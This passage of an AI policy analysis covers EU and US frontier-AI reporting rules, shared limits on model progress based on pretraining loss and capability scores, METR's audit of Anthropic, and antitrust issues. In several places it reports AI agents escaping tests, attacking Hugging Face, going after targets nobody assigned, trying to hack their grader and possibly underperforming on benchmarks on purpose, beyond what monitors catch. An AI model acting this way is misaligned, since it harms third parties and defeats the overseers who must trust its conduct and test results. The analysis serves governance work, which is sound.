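None of the three laws sets a fixed deadline that runs from the finding on 1 March. If the company approves a new forecast on 8 March, it must give the forecast to the AI Office by 15 March, about two weeks before the expected crossing. If approval takes until April, the company doesn't have to tell any authority about the finding before the expected crossing. The two states might first learn of it on 29 April, four weeks after the crossing, and only if it bears on internal use. The public might not learn of it until the model is released.

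Under the code, the company must make sure the risk will stay acceptable before it continues development. Its own framework may also require safeguards, and both states can penalise it for ignoring them. An employee in California who thinks the company is being reckless could go to the Attorney General on 1 March.

An accident would bring earlier deadlines. Suppose that on 15 March the model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's systems, and the developer learns of it that day. Under the code, the developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, so by 20 March. If the event counts as a critical safety incident under state law, the deadline would be 18 March in New York and 30 March in California. A breach that injured nobody and caused limited damage might not count in either state. It is also unclear whether the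 Hugging Face attack of July 2026 would count.

If the model had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, neither state law would treat it as a frontier model, however capable it was. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update that definition.

### Whether EU law covers a model still in testing

The EU deadlines in this example depend on whether the AI Act covers a model before it is placed on the market, a question the Commission has only begun to test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that a separate article also excludes such work from the Act's scope. The most serious accidents of 2026 happened during testing, when these exclusions may apply.

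Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission can also demand information and, where necessary, access to models. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in sales. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

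The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about that summer's attack on Hugging Face and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the Office found insufficient.

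*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Some lawyers think the exemption covers testing.

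The wording supports the lawyers when a model never goes on sale. A research exemption also makes sense, since universities and companies should be able to test prototypes without reporting each one. But the Article 52 notice can fall due before training ends, so some duties under the Act can begin before release. The code covers development before and after a model reaches the market and treats different versions of a model as one model for most purposes, so the Commission could argue that a test version of a model already on sale is covered. Because the code is voluntary, however, it can't extend the Act to models that the Act excludes.

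If the companies win this argument, they might still have to make the forecast of the next tier, because it is part of the framework a signatory needs for the models it already sells. But the duties to test a particular unreleased model and contain its risks would be much harder to enforce. A developer could then use its most dangerous model internally for months and face few EU duties until it decided to sell the model.

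### American intervention without a threshold in law

California and New York can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but neither state's law lets an official stop a release because a model is too dangerous. The federal government has used a different power, export control. Because of an export-control directive, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them. It later restored access.

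Export-control law governs who may receive a technology, especially abroad. It contains no capability thresholds like those in safety frameworks and no standard for classifiers or jailbreak tests. An export-control order can take effect quickly, which helps in an emergency, but a developer cannot prepare for it by meeting a published safety requirement. In the case of Fable 5, the order came after the public had begun using the model. A rule that specified in advance what evidence developers must bring to the government and how long a review could last would have been easier to plan for and harder to use for political or commercial ends.

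Otherwise, the federal government has relied mostly on cooperation. In August, OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay Astra. In late July, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* described the American response to the summer's accidents as "a voluntary framework and a congressional bill".

### Confidential notice to governments

A company could tell a government early and in private, and tell the public later or not at all. The main advantage is that the company can share details that would help an attacker if published, such as which step of a weapons project the model has learned to explain. Officials with classified knowledge may judge those details better than the company can. California's legislature used a similar argument to exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law, saying that publication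 "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

Private notice also makes it easier to report weak evidence. A company that publicly announces a possible biological threat may alarm people, move its share price and encourage competitors to hurry. If the warning proves wrong, people will take the next one less seriously. The code allows for such errors by treating information about future models as "subject to change", so a company can send the AI Office an honest guess without being held to it.

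Governments can sometimes use the time before a threshold is crossed to test the model, warn the operators of power grids and hospitals, or ask companies that make DNA to tighten their screening. In July 2026, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told it about their incidents before the public knew.

The same episode supports the objection that a company choosing what to send can leave out the results that would worry a regulator most. The AI Office later found that the documents the companies had volunteered were inadequate. Confidential notice therefore needs a fixed list of contents, and the regulator needs a right to ask for more. The EU now has both, and the American states mostly lack them.

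A government may also lack the expert staff to act on the notice. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. California sends its reports to an emergency agency and limits internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Those warnings will not help unless someone there can interpret a virology score.

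Secrecy prevents people who could prepare, such as software maintainers and biosecurity researchers, from doing so, and it prevents outsiders from checking whether the company kept its promises. It could even weaken the pressure on the company, which could say it had informed the authorities and carry on. Officials may have their own reasons to keep quiet, particularly if their armed forces or intelligence services want to use the capability.

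These objections apply most strongly to notice that stays secret indefinitely. A law could require a company to tell the government within five business days of finding that a model may be near a threshold, and to publish a short notice within 30 days. In the example above, the government would know by 8 March and the public by 31 March, just before the expected crossing. The public notice could name the threshold, the likely dates and the safeguards due, but leave out the test details. Both state laws already require companies to explain their redactions and keep the full text for five years, and the same rule could apply here.

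New York may be able to do this without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets its office adopt rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would improve safety and transparency. California could add the duty by amending SB 53, and the EU could set a deadline for revising forecasts when it next updates the code.

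## Proposals for limits shared by all leading developers

American and European laws let each developer set its own capability thresholds, so a careful company that stops at one may fall behind its competitors. In 2026 several industry leaders proposed instead that the leading developers agree on a limit before any of them reached it, and that all of them stop there until their safety work caught up.

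### From coordinated pausing to pacing the frontier

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes an early version of a shared limit. Each developer would test its models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model failed the tests would pause some of its research and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would all resume only after they had studied the capability and put safeguards in place. The arrangement could rely on public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or the law. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% thought developers should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

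Under this scheme, one company already has the dangerous model when the pause begins. The scheme also needs tests with clear results, which developers have rarely had in biology. The 2026 proposals would limit general progress instead, so developers could stop before anyone found a specific danger.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which Fortune (2026) described as a request for the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder, they argued that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

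Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in the Hugging Face attack a swarm of OpenAI's agents had gone after targets nobody had assigned them. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

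The plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second step requires a way to measure progress, but KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) pointed out that nobody had offered one.

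### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss as a measure. Pretraining loss shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

1. Developers measure the pretraining loss of their models and share the results.
2. They adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements.
3. Each developer commits not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a concrete milestone.
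4. After reaching the milestone, developers may go on to the next limit.

Pachocki did not say what the milestone should be or who should judge whether a developer had reached it. Without a defined milestone, a limit would commit developers to a pause of unknown length, which is what made Anthropic's old promise so hard to keep. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate mistakes. As a milestone, developers could agree to hold at a limit until such monitors caught, say, 95%.

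Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous amount of text. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Pretraining loss is the average over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity, the term Pachocki uses, is the same quantity on another scale. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

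OpenAI measures loss on a set of its own source code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the main values. The last column converts them into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms and an average over tokens.

| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
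| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The differences in loss look small compared with the differences in what the models can do. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's expectation about the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore a guess from experience, and so would be a limit set just above that range.

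The best argument for agreeing on shared limits soon is the speed of recent progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken OpenAI nearly three years at the old rate, but takes less than five months at the new one.

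Some of the acceleration may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that it admits its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubted but thought possible.

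Pachocki acknowledged four weaknesses in the measure. Companies' figures are hard to compare, loss does not correspond to any test that a developer could act on, loss leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. The comparison problem looks the easiest to solve. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily build a single test set for all companies (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

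### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but said loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. The main reason is that reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, can make a model far more capable with almost no change in pretraining loss.

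*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures comparing loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a model does not have to take every test. For scale, Epoch AI found that the leading score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024.

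| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal to the next two, in Anthropic's own units | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal | 140 |

The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about a year and a half of progress at Epoch's rate. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable and had matched a team of leading virologists on a troubleshooting test. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) had similarly warned about laws that assumed stronger models would come from larger pretraining runs.

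According to Faisal, Kaplan concluded that loss usually indicates the least a model can do, but not the most. A model with very low loss is almost certainly capable, but one with higher loss may be capable too. This is a serious fault in a measure used to set limits, because a limit has to rule out dangerous abilities. Quick biology tests have the opposite weakness, since they can rule out a dangerous ability but not confirm it.

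Most of Kaplan's examples, however, come from a period when OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses, but that loss fell a lot between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. A limit on loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 and caught a good deal of it in 2026. Nobody knows whether most progress in 2027 will come from lower loss or from other improvements.

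Kaplan also warned that a cap on pretraining could push developers towards smaller pretrained models with heavier, and possibly less safe, reinforcement learning. The agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, tried to hack the system that graded them. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic's post raised a second problem, which is that developers could use the time under a cap to find better ways to train. Competition already drives companies to get what they can from reinforcement learning, and a cap would strengthen that incentive.

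In place of a single loss limit, Kaplan proposed three measures:

- a capability score taken after all training, such as the Epoch index;
- direct tests of whether a model can evade the monitors meant to catch it;
- an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Outside auditors working inside each company would check the results for unreleased models. Kaplan linked this to a proposal by Amodei that developers wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. The delay would give people time to examine each model before developers used it to build the next one.

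These measures cover much more than loss does, but they are available later. A developer can watch loss fall during a training run and stop before the model is finished. By the time it can calculate a final capability score, the weights exist and someone could steal them. A model might also underperform on purpose in the benchmarks, and OpenAI said it would probably be unable to catch this reliably in Astra. A shared limit could use loss as an early check and the capability score as the main one.

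Kaplan's post also gives a reason not to use computing power as the measure instead. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California and New York laws define frontier models as those trained with more than that, so some of the world's strongest models may fall outside both laws.

### Gaming the limit and storing up progress

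A developer could try to make its model's loss look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to the first Z in the test text, which would make its loss infinite. An auditor would spot that trick immediately but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to recover any ability the developer has hidden. Some cases would still be hard to judge, such as a developer that starts training its models to predict several tokens at once.

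Stored-up progress, called an overhang, is a harder problem. A loss limit stops a company from training a better model but not from discovering how to train one. Suppose OpenAI holds at a loss of 0.76 for six months while its methods keep improving at the 2026 rate. When the limit lifts or the company breaks it, its next large run could reach about 0.68, passing through the whole range in which Pachocki expects transformative abilities. The real jump would probably be smaller, because researchers would have no stronger models to help them in the meantime.

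Larsen and colleagues still favour a loss limit, because the delay is worthwhile unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the delay prevented. They would prefer to limit research on better pretraining methods as well.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of its computing power that a company uses to make models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and about half of all computing serves customers. Companies would log every workload, and Dean and Larsen argue that thorough auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. The limit would also slow the search for new methods, though a company could later switch its chips back to research.

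A shared limit on capabilities research requires a definition of which work counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let developers evade the limit by relabeling their work. This broader definition also restricts some safety research.

### A general limit compared with a threshold for one danger

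A limit on general capability and a threshold for CBRN weapons have different uses.

| | Loss limit | Capability-score limit | CBRN threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it catches | Better prediction of text | Broad progress from any kind of training | Help with particular weapons |
| What it can miss | Gains from reinforcement learning and tools | A narrow model trained for one dangerous task | Dangers that nobody thought to list |
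| How early | During pretraining | After training | Often after weeks of trials with people |
| How outsiders can verify it | Run the model on a shared text | Run benchmarks and check for underperformance | Judge trials, expert opinion and confidential evidence |
| What a developer does next | Stops until monitoring improves | Stops until monitoring improves | Switches on specific safeguards |

The general limit would hold back medical research along with weapons research, and it would apply equally to models trained with and without dangerous biology texts. But it does not require a developer to foresee how a model might cause harm. OpenAI rated the models involved in the Hugging Face attack below Critical, and its thresholds did not prevent the attack.

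A general limit can also take effect earlier if developers set it high enough. The formula for safety margins still applies, but the margin is added to the dangerous level because loss falls as models improve. At the 2026 rate, loss drops by 0.013 a month. If the dangerous level is 0.70, developers check monthly and safeguards take six months, the margin is 0.013 × 7, or about 0.09. Work on the safeguards should then start at a loss of 0.79, which OpenAI has already passed. Nobody has shown that 0.70 is dangerous, but developers who plan to agree on a limit near it have little time left.

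Developers would still need specific thresholds below any shared limit, because today's models can already find and exploit flaws in well-protected software. A general limit gives developers time to finish their safeguards but does not specify which ones to build.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

No company would keep to a shared limit without some assurance that its rivals were doing the same. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows what outside evaluators can learn. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

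METR estimated that the capability scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further.

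Access also revealed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures. Anthropic's policy also sets its threshold for automated research at two, so a reader of the public version would have thought the company was further from that threshold than its own staff did.

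Although Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence that were missing. This kind of report might be enough for a simple measure. If an evaluator runs a model on a shared text and reports that its loss is above the limit, readers need to trust only the evaluator.

Research speed-up is different, because METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offered another explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The gains from large-scale reinforcement learning may have reached Anthropic later, with less help from AI than METR supposed.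 Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the redacted evidence.

A limit based on research speed-up would therefore be hard to enforce. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the estimated speed-up, a company could claim to be below a limit of two while its rivals claimed it was above. A second evaluator with the same access, or a government office, could at least check the company's interpretation without releasing secrets that would help competitors.

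### Antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a pact to delay better models could look like one. Felstead (2026) argued in June that the law might prevent even a coordinated pause that everyone could verify. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

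On 18 September, within a week of that essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

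Developers could reduce the legal risk by adopting limits separately. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as a measure that each company would use individually. Anthropic delayed training for six weeks without needing an agreement with anyone. But a company that acts alone can drop its limit whenever it likes, so its commitment gives rivals less reason to follow.

Legislation would be firmer than an agreement among developers, and they would not have to settle on a common limit themselves. In November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and pacing of the frontier.

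A law would also partly address the question Karpf (2026) raises in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* about whether the industry should police itself at all. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A shared limit can protect the leader's position, so someone other than the leading companies should set it and judge who has crossed it.

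### Outsiders and defectors

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese developers, whose open-weight models have recently trailed closed models by four to seven months in hacking. If Chinese developers make progress independently, a three-month pause would cut the gap to one to four months, and a longer pause could eliminate it. If they depend on copying the abilities of American models, a pause would slow them too. Amodei's plan therefore ends with international coordination and keeps American export controls in the meantime.

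Members of the agreement would also be tempted to break it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each gain by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the earlier example of two developers, each earned 4 units of profit if both paused and 5 if neither did, while a developer that continued alone earned 8.

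Detection alone does not solve this. Suppose those profits are monthly and the agreement lasts a year. A company that complies earns 48 units. If it cheats and its rival notices after a month and resumes work, it earns 8 units in the first month and 5 in each of the other eleven, or 63 in all. The penalty would have to exceed 15 units to make cheating less profitable than complying. If the rival takes six months to notice, the company that cheats earns 78 units, and the penalty would have to exceed 30.

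Evaluators inside the companies could therefore halve the penalty that an agreement needs, but it would still need a penalty. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not deter a company with billions of dollars in sales. The leaders' fear of an accident may deter them more, especially after the Hugging Face attack, which Altman called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".
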